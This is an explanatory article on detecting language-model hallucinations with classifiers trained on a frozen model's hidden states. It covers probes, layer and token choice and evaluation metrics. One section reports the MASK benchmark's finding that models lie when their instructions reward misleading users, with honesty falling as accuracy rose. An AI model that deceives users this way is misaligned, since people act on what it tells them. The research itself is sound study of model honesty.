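# Detecting Language Model Hallucinations from the Hidden States of a Frozen Model

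## What does it mean to detect hallucinations with a frozen model?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After training on very large collections of writing, it produces fluent prose on almost any subject, but some of that prose is false. Researchers call this false output hallucination, and hallucination detection means flagging it automatically, preferably before a reader relies on it.

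Some hallucination detectors use a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. A small classifier can learn to estimate from these numbers whether a statement is wrong. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights (the billions of stored numbers that determine how it computes) stay the same while the detector is built and run. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025) notes that skipping retraining keeps the extra computation small. Users also get exactly the answers they would have got without the detector.

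Hallucinations can be simple factual errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. They explain such errors statistically. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model fresh from that training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later rounds of training don't reliably fix this, because most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

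### Wrong, unsupported or dishonest

"Hallucination" covers at least two different failures, and people often confuse both with lying.

A factual error, like the invented birthdays, conflicts with the world. A departure from a source conflicts with, or goes beyond, a text that the model was supposed to follow. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. That summary is both factually wrong and unfaithful to its source, but a model can make either error without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model has to answer from that document and writes "Paris", its answer is true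 but unfaithful to the source. Some test collections count this as a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct statement can be labelled a hallucination in RAGTruth, because human annotators marked passages that the supplied text does not support.

Bang and colleagues define the word more narrowly still, as output that conflicts with the training data or the input, and treat factual correctness as a separate matter. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is wrong, but it isn't a hallucination by their definition because it matches the training data. The broader definition is more convenient here. It counts fluent output as a hallucination if it is factually wrong or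 lacks support in the source text it was meant to follow, so it includes the Tokyo answer. That answer is probably hard for any detector that reads hidden states to catch, because nothing in the model's training marks it as doubtful.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. A model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, so it can be tested. A model that answers "Sydney" whenever someone asks for the capital of Australia is making an error, because the capital is Canberra. If it answers "Canberra" to a neutral question but "Sydney" when its instructions reward misleading the user, it is lying, even though the wrong answer is the same. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy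 rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), which is decent evidence that the two are separate properties.

Most research on hidden-state detectors concerns factual error, and so does most of what follows, but the literature uses looser terms. For example, the 2023 paper that introduced SAPLMA, an early and much-cited detector, has "lying" in its title, although the classifier is trained on statements labelled true or false.

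### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A user types "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney."

Before the text reaches the model, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. The model looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector with information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "Australia" comes to reflect that the question is about the country's capital. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. At the top of the stack, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, here "Sydney", appends it to the text and starts on the next.

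The question and answer come to about 14 tokens, counting punctuation. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers, so this one exchange produces around 500 hidden states, each a vector of thousands of numbers.

Building a detector requires choosing which hidden states to read. A detector can read them at the end of the question to predict whether the model will make an error, or near the end of the answer to assess what the model wrote. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tried both positions and found that the best layer for Qwen3-8B was typically around the 25th. A detector can also read every token as it appears. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* to look for invented names, dates and citations in long answers.

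The classifier that does the reading is called a probe, and the simplest version is a linear probe:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state. The probe multiplies each number in h by the corresponding weight in w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. Totals of −2, 0 and 2 become 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88, respectively. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for answers labelled wrong and low for answers labelled right.

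That score is the whole output. If the probe gives "Sydney" a 0.88, it has not produced "Canberra", and it has not consulted an atlas. Someone still has to pick a threshold above which the system warns the user, withholds the answer or sends it for checking. (Some researchers score truthfulness instead of error, so that high means good. Flipping the sign makes the two comparable.)

### Where frozen ends

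"Without parameter updates" is a slightly misleading phrase, because the detector is still trained. A linear probe has one weight per number in the hidden state, plus a constant. For Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion weights, that is about 4,100 trained numbers, all outside the model. Linear probes are the clear case of leaving the model frozen, while other methods intervene inside it.

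Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, train a single vector v, the Truthfulness Separator Vector or TSV. Once the model has finished its answer, they run the text through it again and add v to the hidden states at one layer:

h ← h + λv

where λ sets the strength. The layers above then process the shifted states, and the detector reads the result at the top. Removing v restores the original model exactly. Mrykhin and Malykh make their change at the bottom of the stack instead. They insert a few trained vectors among the input tokens, as if the prompt contained extra words that exist in no vocabulary, and train them together with a linear probe. With M such vectors and hidden states of length d, they train M × d + d + 1 numbers. Five vectors of length 4,096 make that 24,577.

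Fine-tuning is further training that changes how the model computes. In full fine-tuning every weight can move. The popular cheap version is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to avoid storing a complete new model for every task. A layer normally multiplies its input x by a large weight matrix W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

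h = W₀x + BAx

The saving comes from how thin A and B are. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds almost 16.8 million numbers, but if B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the two together hold only 65,536. B is set to zero at the start of training, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

| Method | What training adjusts | Trained numbers on an 8-billion-weight model | Effect on the model's computation |
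|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weighted sum over one hidden state | About 4,100 | None |
| Added vector (TSV) | One vector, added at one layer | About 4,000 | Shifted while scoring; removable |
| Learned prompt | Five input vectors and a probe | About 25,000 | Shifted by the extra inputs; removable |
| LoRA | Thin matrices beside the model's own | 3.4 million in Park and colleagues' comparison | Changed wherever the adapters sit |
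| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 8 billion | Changed throughout |

Researchers usually count a model with a learned prompt as frozen and one with LoRA adapters as fine-tuned, though this is partly a convention. Hu and colleagues describe the original weights in LoRA as "frozen", which is correct because W₀ doesn't change during training. But the adapters take part in the model's computation, and an engineer can merge them into the model by storing W₀ + BA as the new weight matrix. This replaces the original weights, though subtracting BA recovers them. We treat a model with LoRA adapters as fine-tuned.

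Some methods are hard to classify as frozen or not. LoReFT, which Park and colleagues also test, has "fine-tuning" in its name, but it trains small edits to the hidden states and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer could also turn on LoRA adapters only for a second pass that scores the answer, so that the user's answer still comes from the unmodified model. Used this way, LoRA is similar in kind to an added vector, though several hundred times larger.

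Whether the detector alters the text that people receive matters more in practice. Obeso and colleagues compare linear probes, which leave the model's output unchanged, with LoRA probes, which run inside the model as it generates text and can change that text. To limit this, they train the LoRA probes with a penalty that keeps the adapted model's output probabilities close to the original's.

### The rival approaches

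Only someone who can run the model or who controls the servers it runs on can read its hidden states. A customer who queries a company's model over the internet normally gets back text, perhaps with some probabilities. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 16 detectors, sorts methods by the access they require. Several alternatives to reading hidden states need much less access.

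The method that requires the least computation uses token probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been picked from four equally likely options. High perplexity suggests that an answer is unreliable, but a correct answer can also have high perplexity if there were several good ways to word it.

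In repeated sampling, a developer asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. Semantic entropy, a well-known version, compares the answers' meanings rather than their wording. A developer can also ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "false" as the score. A separate model can do the judging instead, but *HalluScan* (2026) notes that it introduces hallucinations of its own.

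Retrieval checking is the most thorough option, but it is slow. A program splits the answer into individual claims, searches for evidence on each, and has a model compare the claim with the evidence. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches. The last option is a fine-tuned checker, a separate model trained to spot unsupported text. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes one called LettuceDetect, which has 395 million weights, few for a language model but far more than a probe has.

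### How to read a detector's score

The standard metric for all of these methods is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The 0.9 is higher than all three right answers' scores, while 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than 0.7. The wrong answer has the higher score in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

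AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a working system has to pick one, so recall at a fixed false positive rate is closer to how a detector is used. Recall is the share of errors that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of correct items that it wrongly flags. A common choice is to allow 10% false positives and report the recall. The example has only three right answers, so a 10% limit allows no false alarms. The threshold then has to be above 0.7, and the detector catches one error in three. If one false alarm is tolerable, the threshold can drop to 0.4 and the detector catches all three errors, although the AUROC is 0.78 in both cases.

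Real detectors show the same gap. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.71 for both perplexity and semantic entropy, but at a 10% false positive rate, perplexity catches 30% of the invented details and semantic entropy catches 39%. Their linear probe has an AUROC of 0.87 and catches 65%.

Even a probe that catches 65% of errors can give more false alarms than correct warnings. If 100 of 1,000 checkable details are wrong, the probe flags 65 of those, but it also flags 90 of the 900 correct ones. The share of false alarms grows as errors become rarer, and AUROC doesn't reflect this because it does not depend on how common errors are.

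AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Among all the answers that a calibrated detector scores at 0.8, about 80% are wrong. Dividing the six scores above by ten keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.78. But the highest score is now 0.09 in a set where half the answers are wrong, and anyone who read it as a 9% risk of error would be badly misled. Agnimo and colleagues use a weaker test, rank calibration, which requires only that answers with higher uncertainty scores be consistently worse on average. Perplexity can pass that test even though it is not a probability.

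## How does a classifier trained on hidden states work?

A probe learns from examples. A developer gathers answers whose truth they can check, records the model's hidden states for each one, and fits a classifier that separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The recipe has six steps:

1. Collect answers. Put a few thousand questions to the model and keep its replies, or take ready-made statements and have the model read them.
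2. Label each one right or wrong.
3. Run the frozen model once over each text and save its hidden states.
4. Choose which layer and which token to read.
5. Fit the classifier on most of the examples.
6. Set a threshold, using examples that the classifier has not seen.

Labelling the model's answers can introduce errors into the training data. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) puts questions such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" to a model and compares each reply with the known answer, "Hartford", mostly using simple matching rules. It leaves out refusals. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) counts an answer as right if its wording overlaps enough with the reference answers, or if a learned similarity score puts it close enough to one of them. It counts every other answer as a hallucination.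 A correct answer in unusual words can therefore be mislabelled, and the classifier then trains on that mistake.

The developer also has to hold back some data for validation and testing. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trains on 70% of the examples, validates on 10% and tests on the remaining 20%. If the model has answered each question several times, all the answers to one question should go in the same set, as Sharma and colleagues do. Otherwise the test set includes questions that were also used in training.

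For a linear probe, p = σ(w · h + b), step 5 means finding the weights w and the constant b. Training picks the values that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

with y = 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The sum over examples penalises confident mistakes. If an answer is wrong and the probe gives it 0.9, the cost is 0.11, but if the probe gives it 0.1, the cost is 2.30. The last term, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. It matters because the probe has around 4,000 weights and often not many more examples, so without a penalty it can fit accidents of the training set.

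### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, designed SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) to find out whether hidden states carry information about factual truth, whatever the subject. They couldn't find a suitable collection of plainly true and plainly false sentences, so they made one.

Azaria and Mitchell's dataset has 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they filled in sentences with values from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and swapping in a value from another row gives the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the scientific facts, they had ChatGPT write well-known facts and then their opposites. Two people checked the results, and the researchers dropped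 the 48 that either checker questioned.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) fed a set of true and false sentences to two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and saved the hidden state of each sentence's final word at five layers. Their classifier is a small feed-forward network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces a negative total with zero. A logistic function at the end converts the result to a probability that the sentence is true. The network has about 1.1 million parameters, roughly 270 times as many as a linear probe.

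Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, then repeated this for each topic. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes this as a way to make the classifier independent of any particular subject. The average accuracy was 71% for OPT at layer 20 and 83% for Llama 2 at layer 16, on data where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy varied a lot by topic. With Llama 2, it was 92% on cities but only 69% on chemical elements, perhaps because the model's training text covered cities better. OPT averaged 54% accuracy when asked directly whether a sentence was true, with a few solved examples in the prompt.

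A network with a million parameters might simply memorise a few thousand training sentences. To test this, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the true and false labels and trained the network again. Its accuracy on its own training data was only 62.5%, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it could not have reached 86.4% by memorising alone.

Sentences that the model wrote itself were harder to classify. OPT generated 245 of them, and three people fact-checked them on the web. With a threshold of 0.5, the best accuracy was 64%, because the classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true when only 49% were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. A threshold that works well for simple sentences made from a table can work badly for a model's own prose, so step 6 needs examples like those the detector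 will be used on.

Researchers have since used the name SAPLMA for different classifiers. Aiersilan tests two "SAPLMA-style" probes, one linear and one with two hidden layers. Others describe the original as logistic regression, another name for the linear probe. Anyone comparing published SAPLMA scores should check which classifier produced them.

### Which layer to read

Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that layers near the input mostly extract low-level features of the text and that the last layer is mostly used to predict the next token. They therefore tried several layers from the middle onward. Later results mostly support using hidden states from the middle layers or slightly later ones.

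Aiersilan rounded the weights of three chat models to 4 bits, so that each model fits on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and trained probes at every layer to tell true answers and claims from false ones. On the three test sets of natural text, the best layer was between 13 and 18 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (roughly 40% to 55% of the way up), and between 19 and 25 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B (roughly 70% to 90%). Linear probes at these layers had AUROCs from 0.90 to nearly 1.00, so the signal is evidently still usable after rounding.

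The best layer also depends on the text. In the SAPLMA experiments, OPT's best layer was 20 on the prepared sentences and 28 on the sentences it generated. Azaria and Mitchell had no good guess why. Testing layers on labelled data is safer than choosing one by a fixed rule.

Reading a poorly chosen layer worsens detection, but only modestly. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared several rules for choosing a layer across three models and three test sets. Always reading the last layer gave an average AUROC of 0.918, always reading the middle one gave 0.941, and reading whichever layer turned out best gave 0.952. Their own method, LayerMix, averages the probes from the five layers that score best in cross-validation on the training data. It reached 0.954 without needing to know in advance which layer would turn out best.

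Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, avoid choosing a single layer by training a probe at every layer and averaging the raw scores, before the logistic function. In all 18 combinations of model and test set, this average beat the single layer that had performed best in training, by 0.55 to 5.15 points (one point is 0.01 of AUROC). Fitting a separate weight for each layer changed the result by at most 0.72 points in either direction. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a plain average over all layers scored 0.944, slightly worse than the best single layer but better than the middle one. Averaging looks like a reasonable default for someone who doesn't want to search for the best layer.

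### Which token, and when

When a model replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", the last token is the full stop. Many detectors read the hidden state there because the model has processed the whole answer by that point. In longer replies, however, the last token can come several sentences after the words that answer the question.

Orgad and colleagues looked for a better token position to probe. They define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text that follows. In their example, "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford". They let models answer freely and trained linear probes at several positions, choosing the best layer for each.

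| Token the probe reads | TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | Math, Mistral-7B | Math, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The TriviaQA columns cover factual errors on trivia questions, and the other two cover wrong answers in mathematics. Reading the exact answer helps in every column. The gain is only 0.02 for Llama on TriviaQA but 0.18 for Mistral on mathematics, which is more than most changes to the classifier itself achieve.

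The drawback is having to find the exact answer in each reply. Orgad and colleagues had to prompt a language model to do this, which adds a step to a method that is attractive because it needs only one pass.

Orgad and colleagues also found a strong signal at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. They interpret this signal as reflecting the model's general ability to answer. It fades as the reply begins, peaks at the exact answer and rises again, less strongly, towards the end. Probing the hidden states before the reply lets a system react before it uses any computation to generate an answer. The DRIFT router, for example, uses a pre-answer probe to decide where to send a question.

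Guo and colleagues also read the hidden states before the model writes its answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, their detector predicted errors with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.81 across six models.

However, a probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question can identify hard questions but can't tell which of several answers to the same question is wrong. If the model answers a question ten times, sometimes correctly and sometimes not, that hidden state is the same each time, so every answer gets the same score. Sharma and colleagues measure how well a detector ranks answers to the same question against each other, and any such probe scores exactly 0.5 on that measure.

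### Why simple probes do well

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many classifiers more complex than a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues found that the added complexity was not worthwhile in their setting.

The study used a paired-example design. The test set supplies a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the model processes each answer without generating text, and the probe receives the hidden state at the last token. The study's three test sets mix the two meanings of hallucination. TruthfulQA tests factual truth, while FaithDial, a set of dialogues, tests faithfulness to a source.

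The average hidden state is μ₀ for right answers and μ₁ for wrong ones. The difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀, called the mean shift, is the direction in which a typical wrong answer differs from a typical right one. Scoring each answer only by how far it lies along δ gives an AUROC of 0.834. CLAP, from *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), is one of the more elaborate methods in the comparison and looks for signs of hallucination across all the layers together.

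| What Lee and colleagues tested | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states with the mean shift removed | 0.499 |
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
| SAPLMA's network | 0.919 |
| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| CLAP | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |

Logistic regression with a strong penalty did best in this table, and none of the 12 other designs that Lee and colleagues built for this task improved on it. Adding a hidden layer to the classifier changed its AUROC by no more than 0.002 when both versions used the same layer of the language model. Aiersilan likewise found that neural networks and linear probes scored within 0.01 of each other in all 12 combinations of model and test set he tried. In these tests, a linear boundary separates right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as a nonlinear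 boundary does.

The probe falls to 0.499 because removing δ gives the right and wrong answers the same average hidden state, and a linear probe depends on a difference in averages. The same removal would lower a probe to about chance on almost any data, so the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 is more informative. It shows that the other directions contribute something, even though they can't separate the classes by themselves.

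A small example shows how. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Right answers centre on (0, 0) and wrong answers on (1, 0), so δ = (1, 0). Within each group both numbers have variance 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, Guo and colleagues give the AUROC of a weighted sum w as

AUROC = Φ(√(J/2)), where J = (w · δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

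Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. J measures the distance between the two groups' average scores relative to the spread inside each group.

The mean direction alone gives w = (1, 0). The distance and the variance are both 1, so J = 1 and the AUROC is Φ(0.71) = 0.76.

The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which here gives (1, −0.8). The distance between the group averages is still 1, but the variance of the score is now 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. That makes J = 2.78 and the AUROC Φ(1.18) = 0.88.

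The second number is useless alone because it has the same distribution in both groups. But it moves with the noise in the first number, so subtracting some of it cancels part of that noise. For example, judged by the first number alone, a right answer at (0.9, 1.0) looks worse than a wrong one at (0.4, −0.7). With the corrected weights, the right answer scores 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.10 and the wrong one scores 0.4 + 0.56 = 0.96, which is the correct order. Without the first number, the second gives an AUROC of 0.5, even though it adds 12 points when combined with the first. Lee and colleagues saw the same collapse.

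The correction is hard to estimate with 4,096 numbers instead of two, because the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries and Lee and colleagues had between 4,135 and 20,000 examples per test set. Shrinkage discriminant analysis uses the same formula, Σ⁻¹δ, but pulls the estimated covariances towards a simpler pattern so that chance correlations affect the result less. It reached 0.920, which closes 0.086 of the 0.118 gap (about 73%) between the mean direction and penalised logistic regression. So most of the apparently complicated structure beyond the mean shift is correlated noise that a linear method can remove. Lee and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.032 may come from distributions that aren't bell-shaped, or from the way the L2 penalty favours some features.

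The penalty has a similar effect to shrinkage, and its strength explains some of the apparent advantage of newer methods over older ones. On chat versions of the three models, strengthening the penalty raised logistic regression's score from 0.935 to 0.957. If a new detector beats a weakly penalised probe by two points, the whole gap may be due to the probe's weak penalty.

Lee and colleagues state that these results apply only to answers the model reads. In a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, they took the mean direction from the paired examples and applied it to answers the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance, and the directions for read and generated answers were almost at right angles, so a probe for generated answers has to be trained on generated answers. Supplied pairs may differ in style as well as truth, though answer length alone gave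 an AUROC of at most 0.61 in these tests.

### The case for reading every layer and token

More elaborate detectors also perform best on generated answers. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) start from the problem of choosing which layer and token to probe. They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of the two and found that the best combination differed between models even on the same questions. On questions about film roles, the best position for Mistral-7B was the first token of the reply at layer 14. Using that position for Llama or Qwen instead of their own best ones lowered performance by about 7 points.

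The ACT-ViT detector reads the hidden states of all layers and all tokens of the reply together. It treats them like a picture, with layers as rows, tokens as columns, and the numbers in each hidden state in place of a pixel's colours. The hidden states take up about 0.2 GB for a reply of 512 tokens from a 50-layer model, so ACT-ViT first shrinks the grid to 8 rows by 100 columns by keeping the largest values in each region. A linear map specific to each language model then converts the hidden states to a common format. Finally, a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images, cuts the grid into patches and produces the score.

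Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested ACT-ViT on three models and five sets of tasks, mostly answering factual questions but also judging whether film reviews were positive. It beat the best single-position linear probe in 14 of the 15 combinations. The differences in AUROC ranged from −0.58 to +7.05 points and averaged 2.8. The largest gain was for Qwen on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, where AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88.

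Some of that gain comes from extra data, because ACT-ViT was trained on all 15 combinations, while each linear probe was trained only on its own. A version of ACT-ViT trained on one combination at a time still beat the linear probe in 11 of 15, by an average of 1.7 points. More capacity alone doesn't explain the gain, since an ordinary network given the same shrunken block often did worse than the linear probe.

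Much of the rest may come from finding the right token. The linear probes in this comparison could read only the first three and last three tokens of a reply, and the exact answer often lies somewhere between. On TriviaQA, ACT-ViT scored 0.84 for Mistral and 0.86 for Llama. In a separate experiment on the same two models, Orgad and colleagues' linear probes scored 0.85 and 0.83 when reading the exact answer. Small differences between separate experiments mean little, but a linear probe on the exact answer seems to be about as good as ACT-ViT. The advantage of ACT-ViT is that it finds the right token without using a second model.

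This would also reconcile it with Lee and colleagues' results. In their tests, the last token came at the end of an answer supplied by the test set, so a fixed position was usually a good one. They cite a contrary finding by Liang and Wang (2025), that small networks beat linear probes on individual tokens of free-form text, and attribute it to the different setting.

LOTUS, Sharma and colleagues' detector, also uses every token but compresses the hidden states much more. It uses layers 15 to 23. For each number in the hidden state, it records the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles across all the reply's tokens, and the same percentiles for the change from one layer to the next. The summary is therefore the same size however long the reply is. The DRIFT difference probe is another detector that uses changes between layers.

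Each summary is a table X with layers as rows and features as columns. LOTUS compresses it in both directions at once:

G = Uᵀ X V

For the table of highest values from Llama-3.1-8B, X is 9 by 4,096. U reduces the nine layers to five combinations, and V reduces the 4,096 features to 64. The method chooses U and V to preserve as much of the variation as possible. Together the compressed tables hold 896 numbers per reply. Only the last stage, a random forest in which 200 decision trees vote, uses labels marking each answer right or wrong.

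LOTUS had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.92 on answers that two models generated for four sets of factual questions. It scored higher than ACT-ViT in six of the eight combinations of model and question set, though by less than 0.2 points in two of them. On TriviaQA, the largest set, it scored lower than ACT-ViT by 1.1 points for one model and 3.1 for the other. It beat HARP, which reads only the final layer, by an average of 7.1 points and scored higher in all eight combinations. Sharma and colleagues did not include a plain linear probe among their eight baselines, so these results don't show how much LOTUS improves on one.

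Their measurements suggest that most of the performance comes from looking at every token, and that the additional layers add about 0.01. For Qwen on TyDiQA, a set of questions that come with a passage containing the answer, detectors using only the highest values from a single layer averaged 0.868 across the nine layers, while the full method, with all nine layers and all three summaries, scored 0.879. This evidence comes from one model and one test set.

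## Can a detector be built with few or no labelled answers?

Labelling answers as true or false is often the most laborious part of building a probe, because someone has to check every answer and do so again for each new model. Unlabelled answers are easy to collect because any model in use produces them. Several methods therefore replace the labels with something a program can compute, such as how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

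With most of these methods, researchers train the detector without labels but then use a small labelled set to choose a layer, set a threshold or work out which end of the detector's scale means "true". It is realistic to build a detector with about a hundred labelled answers, but detectors that use none at any stage are rare.

### A statement and its negation

A yes-no question with a clear answer can't be answered correctly by both "yes" and "no". Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, turns this rule into a training signal. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed it as a way to find out what a model represents as true without telling the probe any right answers. It has four steps:

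1. Turn each question into two texts. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question answered "Yes" and x⁻ is the question answered "No".
2. Run the frozen model over both texts and save the hidden state of the last token.
3. Subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply tell the two final words apart.
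4. Train a linear probe, whose output p is the probability that a text is true, to minimise the average of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term is the confidence loss, which is zero when the probe gives at least one of the two texts a probability of 0. CCS needs both terms, as a few cases show.

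| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With the consistency loss alone, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything. With the confidence loss alone, it could call every text false.

The top and bottom rows have the same loss but opposite verdicts, so training can't determine which side means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test labels and kept the better one. This inflates the measured accuracy only slightly. On 400 balanced items, it would raise the score of random guessing from 50% to about 52%. But someone with no labels would need another way to choose, and Burns and colleagues suggest that "and" statements could provide one in principle.

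CCS was right 71.2% of the time on ten sets of two-choice tasks, averaged over five models. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one option. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same hidden states reached 83.7%, so CCS left much of the available signal unused. The tasks included judging whether reviews were positive and sorting news by topic, so the results are more about correct answers to two-choice questions than about factual errors in a model's own writing.

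In one test, misleading prompts affected CCS less than the model's output. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The hidden states seem to have contained correct information that the output did not express. However, Burns and colleagues add that correctly answered examples had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers.

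CCS assumes that truth is the most prominent difference left between the two texts once step 3 has removed the difference in wording. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that some other difference may be more prominent. In Burns and colleagues' tasks, truth usually seems to have been the most prominent. They subtracted each "No" hidden state from its "Yes" partner and used only the direction along which these differences varied most. This gave 70.1% accuracy, almost as good as CCS.

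### How far do repeated answers spread?

When a model is asked the same question several times, its answers tend to vary more if it is guessing than if it has learned the fact. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures this variation in the hidden states instead of in the words, using a score called EigenScore that requires no training.

The method samples K = 10 answers to one question and takes the hidden state of each answer's last token from the middle layer. After subtracting from each vector the average of its own numbers, it computes the inner product of every pair of vectors. These products form a 10 by 10 covariance matrix Σ, and the score is

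E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI. They measure how much the answers spread out in each independent direction. The constant α = 0.001 stops the logarithm from going to minus infinity when two answers are identical.

For example, with two answers whose vectors have length 1, identical vectors give eigenvalues of 2.001 and 0.001, and E = −3.11. E rises to −0.83 if the vectors' correlation is 0.9, and to about 0 if they are at right angles. Because E rises as the vectors diverge, a high score signals a likely hallucination.

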